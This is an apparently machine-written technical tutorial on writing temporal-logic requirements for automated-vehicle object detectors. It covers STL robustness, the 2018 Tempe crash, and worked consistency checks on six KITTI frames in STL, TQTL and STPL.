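# Writing Requirements for Object Detectors in Signal Temporal Logic

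## Object detectors, frame-by-frame scores and signal temporal logic

An object detector is a program, in practice a trained neural network, that takes a camera image and outputs a list of the objects in it. Automated vehicles use detectors to find pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. Engineers first used it on electronic circuits, where a formula can require a voltage to settle within a given time after a switch closes. For a detector, an STL formula can require that a pedestrian detected with high confidence remain detected for the next second, and a program can then check a recorded drive against the formula. The usual detector scores cannot capture this requirement because they evaluate each image separately.

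### What a detector and a tracker output

For each frame of a video, the detector outputs zero or more detections. Each detection consists of a box (a rectangle around the object, given by four numbers in pixels), a class from a fixed list such as car, pedestrian or cyclist, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The score need not equal the probability that the detection is correct. A basic detector's output for one frame does not depend on earlier frames.

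A second program, the tracker, links detections in successive frames that probably belong to the same object into a track and gives them the same identity number. Trackers also make mistakes. In an identity switch, one object's number passes to another object, so the track describes two different objects.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with six frames from KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes filmed from a car. The second frame is time-stamped 0.04 seconds and contains three objects, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Object 2 has the class cyclist and a confidence of 0.57. In the third frame, a cyclist from the first two frames has the class pedestrian.

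### Scoring one frame at a time

Scoring a detector requires ground truth, meaning labels that say what was really in the scene. The scorer tries to pair each detected box with a labelled one. The common test is intersection over union: the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together, has to exceed a threshold such as 0.5. Other tests exist; *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) uses the distance between the centres of the boxes. A detection with a partner is a true positive (TP), a detection without one is a false positive (FP), and a labelled object that no detection matches is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

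precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. *CaTDet* (2018), a paper on efficient detection in video, gives an example in which one object is in view for five frames. The detector outputs seven detections, three correct and four false, and misses the object in two frames, so precision is 3/7 and recall is 3/5.

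Both ratios depend on the confidence below which the user discards detections. A lower cut-off usually raises recall and costs precision. Average precision (AP) condenses the whole trade-off into one number by stepping through the cut-offs and weighting each precision by the gain in recall:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

Suppose a strict cut-off gives recall 0.4 and precision 1.0, a medium one gives 0.6 and 0.75, and a loose one gives 0.8 and 0.5. Then AP = 0.4 · 1.0 + 0.2 · 0.75 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.65. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. The COCO benchmark's version also averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, as *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains.

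These formulas do not include time, so shuffling the frames of a test video would not change the scores computed from the same detections. In the two invented ten-frame sequences below, one pedestrian is in view throughout, and a cross marks each frame in which the detector found the pedestrian.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered misses | x | – | x | – | x | x | – | x | – | x |
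| One long gap | x | x | x | x | – | – | – | – | x | x |

Recall is 6/10 in both rows. If the camera takes ten frames a second and the car drives at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the car never travels more than 4 metres between detections in the upper row, but it travels 10 metres between frames 4 and 9 in the lower row. Braking from that speed at 7 metres per second squared takes about 29 metres, so 10 metres is a large part of the distance available for stopping if the pedestrian turns into the road just after frame 4. A tracker can bridge a gap by extrapolating the last known motion, which is a fair guess over a fifth of a second but less reliable over half a second, because a person has time to stop, start or turn round.

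The lower row can be better, though. Some software accepts an object only after, say, three consecutive detections. Under that rule, the car would accept the pedestrian at frame 3 in the lower row but never in the upper row. Which pattern of misses is more harmful depends on how the rest of the vehicle uses the detections.

Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, compared a wide range of detectors on video and found that most methods greatly increased the delay before detection but barely changed average precision. *CaTDet* reports mean delay because nothing can respond to an object until it is first detected. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) uses two pairs of near-identical images to show what average accuracy misses. The detector has the same average accuracy on both pairs, but it finds the same object in both images of one pair and a different object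 in each image of the other.

One remedy is to measure continuity. *Following the Flow* (2026) reports the mean length of unbroken runs of detections and the longest run of misses. The two rows above differ on both metrics, with mean runs of 1.2 and 3 frames and longest runs of misses of 1 and 4 frames. But each such metric measures one fixed temporal property. An engineer who cares about another property, or about the same one only under certain conditions, has to devise another metric.

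### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash but never assigned her a stable class.

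| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | left lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
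| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The right-hand column follows from the middle one. The software predicted an object's path from the goal typical of its class (a vehicle in a lane follows the lane) and from its tracking history (the places where the sensors had already found it). Each time the class changed, the software stopped using the history, so its prediction ignored the record of a person moving steadily across the road. An object of class "other" had no goal either, and the software treated it as static. The system did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as designed, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

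A frame-by-frame score for the class "pedestrian" would count all of these frames as misses. A system that had called her a bicycle throughout would get the same score, although a consistent wrong label would at least have preserved the history. That probably would not have been enough, because at 2.5 seconds, with the label "bicycle" unchanged since the previous reading, the software still predicted a bicycle riding along the next lane.

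The changing class did not cause the crash on its own. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from a system that could not classify this pedestrian or predict her path. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes.

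Hekmatnejad and colleagues draw a plain-English requirement from the case: a new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. According to the NTSB's table, the system had broken this rule by 4.2 seconds before impact, when it changed the object's class from "other" to "vehicle" 1.4 seconds after first detecting it. Identifying this violation doesn't require knowing what the object really was.

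### Signal temporal logic

Temporal logic, which has words such as "always" and "eventually", came into systems design in the 1970s as a way to specify programs. Its early forms described sequences of true-or-false states. Metric Temporal Logic later added time limits, and Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced STL, which adds comparisons on real numbers to Metric Temporal Logic. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, gives a typical early use, in which a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value and, whenever a trigger rises, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. The language has changed little since. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) gives essentially the same grammar and calls STL a common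 choice for computer-controlled machines.

A formula applies to a trace, the recorded sequence of values of one or more quantities, each value with its time stamp. The smallest formula is a predicate, a comparison such as "confidence is above 0.7", or simply a yes-or-no signal such as "detected". Larger formulas come from this grammar, in which A and B stand for any formulas:

```
A, B ::= true | predicate | not A | A and B | A until[a, b] B
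```

The interval after "until" is a time window, counted from the moment the formula is evaluated. The other operators are abbreviations. "A or B" means that A and B are not both false. "A implies B" means "(not A) or B", so it is true whenever A is false. "Eventually A" is short for "true until A", and "always A" is short for "not eventually not A". In research papers, "always" usually appears as a small square and "eventually" as a diamond.

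| Formula | True at time t when |
|---|---|
| always[a, b] A | A is true at every sample from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a, b] A | A is true at one or more samples from t + a to t + b |
| A until[a, b] B | B is true at some moment from t + a to t + b, and A is true at every sample from t up to that moment |
| historically[a, b] A | A was true at every sample from t − b to t − a |
| once[a, b] A | A was true at one or more samples from t − b to t − a |
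| A since[a, b] B | B was true at some moment from t − b to t − a, and A has been true at every sample after it, up to and including t |

Authors differ on whether A must also hold at the moment when B becomes true, and some leave out time t. The table follows the convention for sampled traces in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018), which used STL to test a simulated car with learned perception. The entry for "since" applies the same convention backwards in time. The last three operators refer to the past. In *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) count causality as an advantage of past formulas, meaning that their truth at time t depends only on values a monitor has already received.

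Operators nest, and their order matters. With frame 1 at time 0 and ten frames a second, take these two formulas on the ten-frame sequences:

```
always[0, 0.7 s] eventually[0, 0.2 s] detected
eventually[0, 0.7 s] always[0, 0.2 s] detected
```

The upper formula requires at least one detection in every stretch of three frames. The sequence with scattered misses satisfies it, and the one with the long gap violates it because frames 5, 6 and 7 are all misses. The lower formula requires three detections in a row somewhere, which the sequence with the long gap satisfies and the one with scattered misses does not. The two sequences have the same recall, but each formula is violated by the kind of failure that matters to one kind of software.

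The outer limit of 0.7 seconds is needed because recordings end. Under the usual reading of a finite trace, "always" holds if nothing violates it before the end. Without the limit, the scattered sequence would pass a test it should fail, because "always[0, 0.2 s] detected" would be true at frame 10 based on that frame alone.

### Robustness

A true-or-false verdict hides how close the call was. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, start from two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One of the two only just manages it, and a little noise makes it fail. Their remedy was to compute a number, the robustness, that is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it, with the size showing the margin. They worked it out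 for Metric Temporal Logic, and it carries over to STL directly. Writing ρ(A) for the robustness of A at the time of evaluation, the rules are:

```
ρ(x > c)              = x − c
ρ(x < c)              = c − x
ρ(not A)              = −ρ(A)
ρ(A and B)            = minimum of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
ρ(A or B)             = maximum of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
ρ(A implies B)        = maximum of −ρ(A) and ρ(B)
ρ(always[a, b] A)     = minimum of ρ(A) over the window
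ρ(eventually[a, b] A) = maximum of ρ(A) over the window
```

The robustness of "A until B" at time t is computed in two steps. Each moment in the window gets a value, which is the minimum of B's robustness at that moment and A's robustness at every sample from t until just before it. The robustness of the formula is the maximum of these values over the window. "Historically", "once" and "since" follow the same rules as "always", "eventually" and "until", but with the window in the past.

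A trace has confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. For "always[0, 0.2 s] confidence > 0.6", the margins (confidence minus threshold) are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The minimum is 0.1, so the trace satisfies the formula with robustness 0.1. For "eventually[0, 0.2 s] confidence > 0.85", the margins are 0.05, −0.15 and −0.05, and the robustness is the maximum, 0.05. Joining the two formulas with "and" gives the smaller robustness, 0.05. If the threshold in the "always" formula rises to 0.75, its margins become 0.15, −0.05 and 0.05. Its robustness is then −0.05, so the trace narrowly violates it.

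An example with "until" is "confidence > 0.6 until[0, 0.2 s] confidence < 0.75". The right-hand margins are −0.15, 0.05 and −0.05. At 0 seconds there is no earlier sample, so the minimum is −0.15. At 0.1 seconds it is the smaller of 0.05 and the earlier left-hand margin, 0.3, which is 0.05. At 0.2 seconds it is the smallest of −0.05 and the earlier left-hand margins, 0.3 and 0.1, which is −0.05. The formula's score is the largest of these three minimums, 0.05. It comes from the second frame, where the confidence dips below 0.75.

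*Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) states two theorems that make the robustness value useful. First, if the robustness is not zero, its sign shows whether the formula is true or false. Second, if a trace satisfies the formula with robustness r, every other trace that differs from it by less than r at each moment also satisfies the formula. In the example, "always above 0.6" would still hold if each of the three confidences shifted by less than 0.1. Fainekos and Pappas prove the matching result for violations. A robustness of exactly zero gives no verdict, because the value lies on the boundary, where the calculation does not distinguish "above" from "at or above".

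The number can understate the real margin. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and a formula that requires the value to always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Each half has a margin of 1, so the rules yield 1, although the signal would have to move by 2 to break the formula. The number also reflects only the worst moment, at least for "always", so confidences of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 would score the same 0.1 as the trace above. The guarantee covers changes in the values but not in the time stamps, so a detection that arrives one frame late can turn a pass with a wide margin into a failure. Yes-or-no signals have no meaningful margin, and Bartocci and colleagues assign them plus or minus infinity.

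A graded result still helps in testing. Tuncali and colleagues searched simulated drives for cases with robustness close to zero, where the car collides at very low speed, because those cases mark the border between passing and failing.

All of these definitions assume a fixed set of named quantities, such as a single confidence score that has a value at every moment, but a detector outputs a list whose length changes from frame to frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues conclude that STL cannot directly express requirements on a perception system, and they use a logic that can refer to every object in a frame. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, go further and replace predicates on a few named variables with predicates on a network's internal representations. Using plain STL therefore requires first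 turning the detector's list into signals.

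## Turning detector output into signals a formula can read

Before writing an STL formula, an engineer has to decide which entries in the detector's list become signals, what value a signal takes when its object is not in the list, whether to count time in frames or in seconds, and whether to record ground truth next to the detections. Each choice can change whether the same recording passes or fails.

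### Six frames from KITTI

Hekmatnejad and colleagues publish the full detector output for their six KITTI frames. They used a system based on SqueezeDet, a neural network detector, with three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian). They assigned the identity numbers by hand and assumed a rate of 25 frames a second. The table gives their values without the vertical box limits. Frames count from 0, and "left" and "right" are the horizontal limits of the box in pixels.

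| Frame | Time (s) | Object | Class | Confidence | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | car | 0.88 | 58 | 220 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479 | 690 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | pedestrian | 0.63 | 522 | 632 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | pedestrian | 0.64 | 861 | 954 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 | car | 0.88 | 61 | 217 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 2 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493 | 699 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 3 | pedestrian | 0.64 | 877 | 972 |
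| 2 | 0.08 | 1 | car | 0.89 | 58 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 2 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511 | 724 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 3 | pedestrian | 0.64 | 911 | 1001 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1 | car | 0.92 | 56 | 216 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 2 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493 | 705 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 3 | pedestrian | 0.72 | 541 | 649 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 4 | car | 0.58 | 926 | 1004 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 5 | pedestrian | 0.76 | 938 | 998 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1 | car | 0.91 | 53 | 217 |
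| 4 | 0.16 | 2 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551 | 658 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1 | car | 0.92 | 52 | 216 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2 | cyclist | 0.62 | 506 | 695 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 3 | pedestrian | 0.68 | 552 | 669 |

Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that the identity numbers contain errors. Number 1 stays with one car throughout. Number 3 starts on a pedestrian in the middle of the image, and one frame later it is on a pedestrian at the right who previously had number 4. By frame 3 it is back in the middle. In frame 4 the pedestrian in the middle has number 2, which belonged to a cyclist in frame 3. Real trackers produce identity switches too, so a requirement that works only with perfect numbers is not much use.

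### One signal per track or per slot

The obvious choice is to give each track its own set of signals. Track 3 would get the yes-or-no signals "detected3" and "pedestrian3" and the numerical signals "confidence3", "left3" and "right3". The values of "confidence3" are 0.63, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.72, followed by a missing value and then 0.68.

The alternative is a fixed slot, a role that different objects can fill, such as "the nearest object in the car's lane" or "the most confident pedestrian". In the six frames, the highest confidence of any pedestrian is 0.64, 0.64, 0.65, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.68, so a formula that requires this signal to stay above 0.6 holds with robustness 0.04. But the value comes from a detection on the right of the image in frames 0, 1 and 3 and from one in the middle in frames 2, 4 and 5, and after frame 3 the detector no longer reports anyone on the right. A slot can therefore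 show whether the car has detected at least one pedestrian, but not whether it has kept track of a particular one.

Either way, the number of signals is fixed. In *PerceMon*, a paper on a monitoring tool for perception systems, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) accept that STL can handle a fixed number of objects through signal variables, but not arbitrarily many per frame. For a finished recording, a script can get around this by counting the tracks and writing one copy of the formula for each. The six frames would need five copies, or ten for a requirement on pairs of objects, and a busy street has far more than five tracks. This doesn't work while the car is driving, because the number of tracks isn't known in advance.

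### When the object is missing

Track 3 has no detection in frame 4. In the other five frames, its confidence exceeds 0.6 by at least 0.03, so the verdict on "always[0, 0.2 s] confidence3 > 0.6" depends entirely on how the engineer fills the gap.

| Treatment of frame 4 | Verdict | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence set to 0 | false | −0.6 |
| Value unknown | unknown | between −0.6 and 0.03 |
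| Last value (0.72) carried forward | true | 0.03 |
| Frame left out | true | 0.03 |

Filling gaps with zero confidence is simple and strict, and it suits requirements where losing an object is the danger. However, the robustness of −0.6 is just the filler value minus the threshold, so it doesn't reflect any measurement. Zero also favours the detector when a formula sets an upper limit, because a missing object satisfies "confidence < 0.8" by a wide margin. Zero is unsuitable for positions because a left limit of 0 means that the box touches the edge of the image, so a filled gap would look like a jump of several hundred pixels.

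Handling unknown values requires a logic with a third truth value. In Stephen Kleene's version, "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown. "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown. The negation of unknown is unknown. "Always" is an "and" over all the frames it covers, and "eventually" is an "or" over them. A formula can therefore still be true or false when the value in one frame is unknown. "Always above 0.65" is false whatever the value in frame 4, because frame 0 has 0.63, and "eventually above 0.7" is true because the value in frame 3 is above 0.7.

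*Towards Proved Formal Specification and Verification of STL Operators as Synchronous Observers* (2023) uses Kleene's three-valued logic to evaluate STL while a system runs. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) also uses three truth values, for a monitor that only partly knows what the system has done. When data are only late, "unknown" is temporary. In the 2023 paper, every STL window has an end, and the verdict is always available after it. A missed detection never arrives, so someone still has to decide whether a final "unknown" counts as a pass.

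The logics made for perception data take a blunter approach. In STPL, the language of Hekmatnejad and colleagues, any comparison that involves an object absent from the current frame is false. For an absent object, "confidence < 0.8" is therefore false, but "not (confidence ≥ 0.8)" is true, although the two mean the same for any actual number. Moving a "not" to simplify a formula can thus change its verdict.

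In plain STL it is safer to keep detection and confidence as separate signals and to write the convention into the formula:

```
always[0, 0.2 s] (detected3 and confidence3 > 0.6)
always[0, 0.2 s] (detected3 implies confidence3 > 0.6)
```

The version with "and" treats the gap as a failure and is false on track 3. The version with "implies" ignores the gap and is true on that track. Both results hold whatever filler the confidence signal contains.

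Which version is right depends on why the detection is missing, and the track looks the same whatever the reason. The detector's score may have fallen below the cut-off for reporting a detection. If that cut-off is lower than the formula's threshold, the missing score would have failed the comparison anyway, so "false" is fair. The object may instead have left the picture or gone behind a truck, in which case a failure verdict would be a false alarm. Or the tracker may have given the object a different number, as in frame 4, where the pedestrian in the middle is detected with confidence 0.80 but has number 2.

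### Frames or seconds

A time limit in seconds suits requirements about events on the road, because a pedestrian walks at the same speed whatever the camera's frame rate. A limit in frames suits requirements about software behavior, such as a tracker that accepts an object after three consecutive detections. The two limits are interchangeable only while the frame rate is steady. If the camera drops frames, a window in seconds contains fewer samples, which makes "always" easier to satisfy, and a window in frames covers more time.

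STPL allows limits in both frames and seconds, even within one formula. For example, Hekmatnejad and colleagues formalise a requirement that each object must exist in the next two frames during one second. Their formula applies this requirement to new objects, but not when the next frames come more than a second later, so an object does not count as vanished if the camera stalls.

A short window given in seconds may contain no frames. At 25 frames a second, no frame falls between 0.01 and 0.03 seconds after the current one, so "always[0.01 s, 0.03 s] A" is true for every A, and the matching "eventually" is false. The window should also not end exactly on a frame. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.16 − 0.12 is slightly larger than 0.04, so a program may drop the next frame from a window of 0.04 seconds. A limit of 0.05 avoids this. The times in the table also assume a particular frame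 rate. At ten frames a second, a window of 0.05 seconds would contain only the current frame, and a requirement about the next frame would check nothing.

### With or without ground truth

A formula that uses only detector output checks the detector's outputs against each other. It needs no labels, so it works on the road, where none exist, and it catches flickering classes and vanishing boxes. It can't catch an object that the detector never reported. A detector that outputs nothing satisfies every requirement of the form "for all detected objects".

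If the trace includes ground truth, the engineer can add signals for the labelled objects and require, for example, that a labelled pedestrian have a matching detection within half a second. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, requirements can then specify how much, how often and under what conditions the output may deviate from the labels. Their own examples use either detector output or labels, never both. By running a formula about occlusion (one object hiding another) on the labels alone, they found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 KITTI tracking sequences they checked.

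### Objects as variables

Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes the need to fix the number of signals. Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent document, describes the method. A TQTL trace is a sequence of frames, each a set of detections with their identity numbers. The grammar, with words in place of symbols, is:

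```
A, B ::= true | predicate | x. A | exists id@x: A | x ≤ y + n
         | not A | A or B | A until B
```

"Exists id@x: A" is true if at least one object in the current frame makes A true. "For all id@x: A" is short for "not exists id@x: not A". The program that evaluates the formula tries every object in the frame, so the formula doesn't have to be copied for each object. TQTL returns a number, as robustness does in STL. "Exists" takes the maximum over the objects in the frame, so "for all" takes the minimum. A value of exactly zero counts as a violation in TQTL, although it gives no verdict in STL.

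The other new element is the freeze operator. "x. A" stores the current time as x and then evaluates A, and "id@x" stores the time at which the quantifier picked the object. Later parts of the formula can use x to look up values from that time. Suppose a rule forbids an object's confidence from falling by more than 10 per cent from one frame to the next. For object 2, x stores frame 0, where the confidence is 0.75, so the confidence in frame 1 must be at least 0.9 times that, or 0.675. It is 0.57, so the rule fails. A predicate in plain STL reads only current values, so you would have to compute the ratio in advance and add it to the trace as another signal. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a project poster, uses the freeze operator in a rule that an object confidently detected as a cyclist must remain classified as one for five frames.

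### Boxes as regions

A TQTL predicate can use box coordinates, for example to compute the distance between two centres, but the language has no operations on regions. Spatio-temporal Quality Logic (STQL), which Balakrishnan and colleagues use in their tool, and Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) both add such operations. They represent a box as a set of points, and a formula can take the intersection, union or complement of these sets, test whether the result is empty, and compute its area. A formula can also refer to the edges and centre of a box.

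STPL also applies "always" and "eventually" to regions. The spatial "always" of a box is the intersection of its positions over the window, and the spatial "eventually" is their union. For object 1 in the table, the six boxes share the horizontal range from 61 to 216 pixels, and their vertical ranges also overlap, so the intersection is not empty. For object 3, it is empty as early as frame 1, because the box from 522 to 632 and the box from 877 to 972 have no column of pixels in common. An object does not move 355 pixels in 0.04 seconds while every other box moves by less than 20, so the empty intersection reveals an identity error without any ground truth.

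A formula can also go wrong by pairing a quantifier with the wrong connective. Balakrishnan and colleagues formalise the requirement that each object's box overlap its own box in the previous frame by at least 30 per cent. Their printed formula has the form "there exists an object B in the previous frame such that, if B is the same object, the boxes overlap". Any other object in that frame makes this true, because the "if" part is false for that object. Object 3 in frame 1 would pass because the car is in the previous frame. The usual pairing is "exists" with "and", and "for all" with "implies".

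### One requirement in both languages

Hekmatnejad and colleagues have a requirement that a pedestrian detected with a confidence above 0.8 must not fall below 0.7 during the next second. (It also forbids overlap with other boxes.) No pedestrian in the six frames exceeds 0.8, so smaller numbers make a better example: after a confidence above 0.7, the object must still be a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.6 in the next frame. In STL, for track 3 only:

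```
always[0, 0.18 s] ( (pedestrian3 and confidence3 > 0.7) implies
    always[0, 0.05 s] (pedestrian3 and confidence3 > 0.6) )
```

The outer window covers frames 0 to 4, so that every frame it tests has a successor. The condition holds only in frame 3, where the confidence is 0.72. In frame 4, track 3 has no detection, so "pedestrian3" is false and the trace violates the formula.

STPL does not attach time windows to its operators. It stores a time and then compares. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give translation rules, of which this is the one for "always", with τ for the time of the frame under evaluation:

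```
always[a, b] A   =   x. always ( (a ≤ τ − x ≤ b) implies A )
```

Applying the rule to both windows, and replacing track 3 by a quantifier, gives:

```
x. always ( τ − x ≤ 0.18 implies
    for all A@y: ( (class(A) = pedestrian and confidence(A) > 0.7) implies
        always ( τ − y ≤ 0.05 implies
            exists B: ( B = A and class(B) = pedestrian
                        and confidence(B) > 0.6 ) ) ) )
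```

Because the formula picks A with "@y", "confidence(A)" always returns the value from the frame in which it picked A. The formula therefore needs the variable B to read the value in a later frame, where it searches for an object B with the same identity number as A.

The last quantifier also determines whether a missing detection counts as a failure. "Exists B: (B = A and ...)" is false if the number is absent from the frame, so the missing detection fails. It would pass with "for all B: (B = A implies ...)", which is true when no B matches. In plain STL, the same choice is between "detected3 and" and "detected3 implies".

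The STPL formula tests objects 3 and 5 in frame 3 and object 2 in frame 4. All three detections fail the test because objects 3 and 5 are absent from frame 4 and object 2 is classified as a cyclist in frame 5. The quantifiers are convenient, but evaluating them takes more computing time as the number of objects and nested quantifiers grows.

### When the identity numbers are wrong

Two of these three failures come from the tracker. The detector places the pedestrian in the middle of the image at 541 to 649 pixels in frame 3 (confidence 0.72), 551 to 658 in frame 4 (0.80) and 552 to 669 in frame 5 (0.68). It met the requirement for this person, but the tracker changed the person's number from 3 to 2 and back to 3.

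The comparison "B = A" assumes that each object keeps a unique number throughout the recording. Arizona State University calls this assumption necessary. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also make it, and say that relaxing it would require reasoning with probabilities, which they leave aside. Some requirements don't depend on it. For example, checking whether any frame contains two objects of the same class only requires the numbers to differ within each frame.

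For the rest, they propose a substitute that replaces the equal numbers with an overlap between the old box and the new one, together with equal classes. (Their template again has "implies" inside "exists", so "and" is the safer reading.) The innermost part of the formula becomes:

```
exists B: ( box(A) overlaps box(B) and class(B) = class(A)
            and confidence(B) > 0.6 )
```

| Detection above 0.7 | Same number in the next frame | Overlapping pedestrian in the next frame |
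|---|---|---|
| Frame 3, object 3 | none | 551 to 658, confidence 0.80 |
| Frame 3, object 5 | none | none |
| Frame 4, object 2 | cyclist, confidence 0.62 | 552 to 669, confidence 0.68 |

Only object 5 still fails, and rightly so: the detector reports nobody at the right of the image in frames 4 and 5.

The overlap version is not equivalent to the identity version, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues expect objects that pass the identity version to pass the overlap version too if the frame rate is high enough. In the table, the pedestrian at the right has a box from 861 to 954 in frame 0 and from 938 to 998 in frame 3, so after 0.12 seconds the two boxes share only 16 columns of pixels. After a full second, comparing this person's box with the original would be useless, so the overlap test is best kept to neighbouring frames.

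The substitute can also match the wrong person in a crowd. Requiring equal classes reduces that risk, but then the substitute can't be used for one important requirement, that an object's class must not change. For example, object 2 changes from cyclist to pedestrian between frames 1 and 2. If the classes must be equal, the cyclist has no match in frame 2, so the change of class shows up as a disappearance. If they can differ, the substitute risks confusing two people in frames 0, 3 and 5, where a cyclist and a pedestrian occupy overlapping boxes in the middle of the image.

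### Position without time

Some requirements concern only where a box is in a single image. In *Specification Based Testing of Object Detection for Automated Driving Systems via BBSL*, Tanaka, Aoki and colleagues write these in the Bounding Box Specification Language (BBSL). BBSL represents a box as a horizontal and a vertical interval, and can state that one interval lies below, contains or overlaps another. It has no temporal operators, but Tanaka and colleagues say it can describe positions in more detail than STQL.

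Under their basic specification, the car must stop if the vertical interval of the vehicle ahead overlaps, or is nearer than, a "stopping distance" interval near the bottom of the image. Otherwise, it need not. The test applies the specification to both the labelled box and the detected box, and the detector passes if both lead to the same decision. On 2,736 vehicles in 349 KITTI images, one detector passed for 92.4 per cent of the vehicles, against 79.7 per cent in a conventional test that required an intersection over union of 0.6.

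The BBSL test was more lenient overall because it ignores errors that do not affect the decision, such as a box that is too wide. But it also flagged 28 vehicles that passed the overlap test, because the labelled box implied a stop and the detected box did not. A vehicle that the detector missed altogether has no detected box to compare, and it falls outside the specification because the specification assumes that a vehicle exists. Tanaka and colleagues count such misses as failures for safety's sake, even though they consider one of their examples, a distant car half hidden by a building, harmless.

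## Writing requirements that detections stay consistent over time

A consistency requirement forbids implausible changes in an object's existence, class or position from one frame to the next. Most follow one of four patterns: a new object must persist for a few frames, its class must stop changing, its box must move smoothly, and it may disappear only for a reason visible in the image. Checking these requirements takes no ground truth, and the six KITTI frames are few enough to check each requirement by hand.

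Some of the rules refer to the previous frame, using the STL formula "once[0.03 s, 0.05 s] A". At 25 frames a second, this window contains only the frame 0.04 seconds earlier. In frame 0 the window is empty, so "once" is false. "Always" without a window covers the rest of the recording.

### A new object must persist

A detection that lasts a single frame is either a false alarm or a real object that the detector then lost. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore require a newly detected object to exist in the next two frames as well. For track 4 alone, the STL formula is:

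```
always[0, 0.13 s] (
    (detected4 and not once[0.03 s, 0.05 s] detected4)
    implies always[0, 0.09 s] detected4 )
```

The condition before "implies" is true when track 4 is present but was absent one frame earlier. The inner window covers the current frame and the next two. Frame 3 is the last frame in the outer window, because later frames do not have two frames after them. Track 4 is new in frame 0 and missing in frame 1, so the formula is false.

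The STPL version covers every object. In it, x stores both the time and the frame number, and F is the number of the frame under evaluation. "Previously" refers to the preceding frame and is true if there is no preceding frame.

```
always for all A@x: (
    (previously for all C: C ≠ A) implies
    always ( (τ − x ≤ 1 and F − x ≤ 2) implies exists B: B = A ) )
```

Object 4 violates this rule in frame 0, and objects 4 and 5 violate it in frame 3. But some identity numbers in this recording are wrong, and the result for the four objects in frame 0 changes if the rule matches objects by overlapping boxes of the same class instead of by identity number.

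| New in frame 0 | Same number in frames 1 and 2 | Overlapping box of the same class in frames 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, car | both | both |
| 2, cyclist | both | frame 1 only |
| 3, pedestrian in the middle | both | frame 2 only |
| 4, pedestrian at the right | neither | both |

The number-based rule gets both pedestrians wrong. It fails the one on the right, whom the detector reported in all three frames, and passes the one in the middle, whom the detector missed in frame 1. The rule didn't catch the miss because the tracker had moved number 3 to the other pedestrian, so the number was still present.

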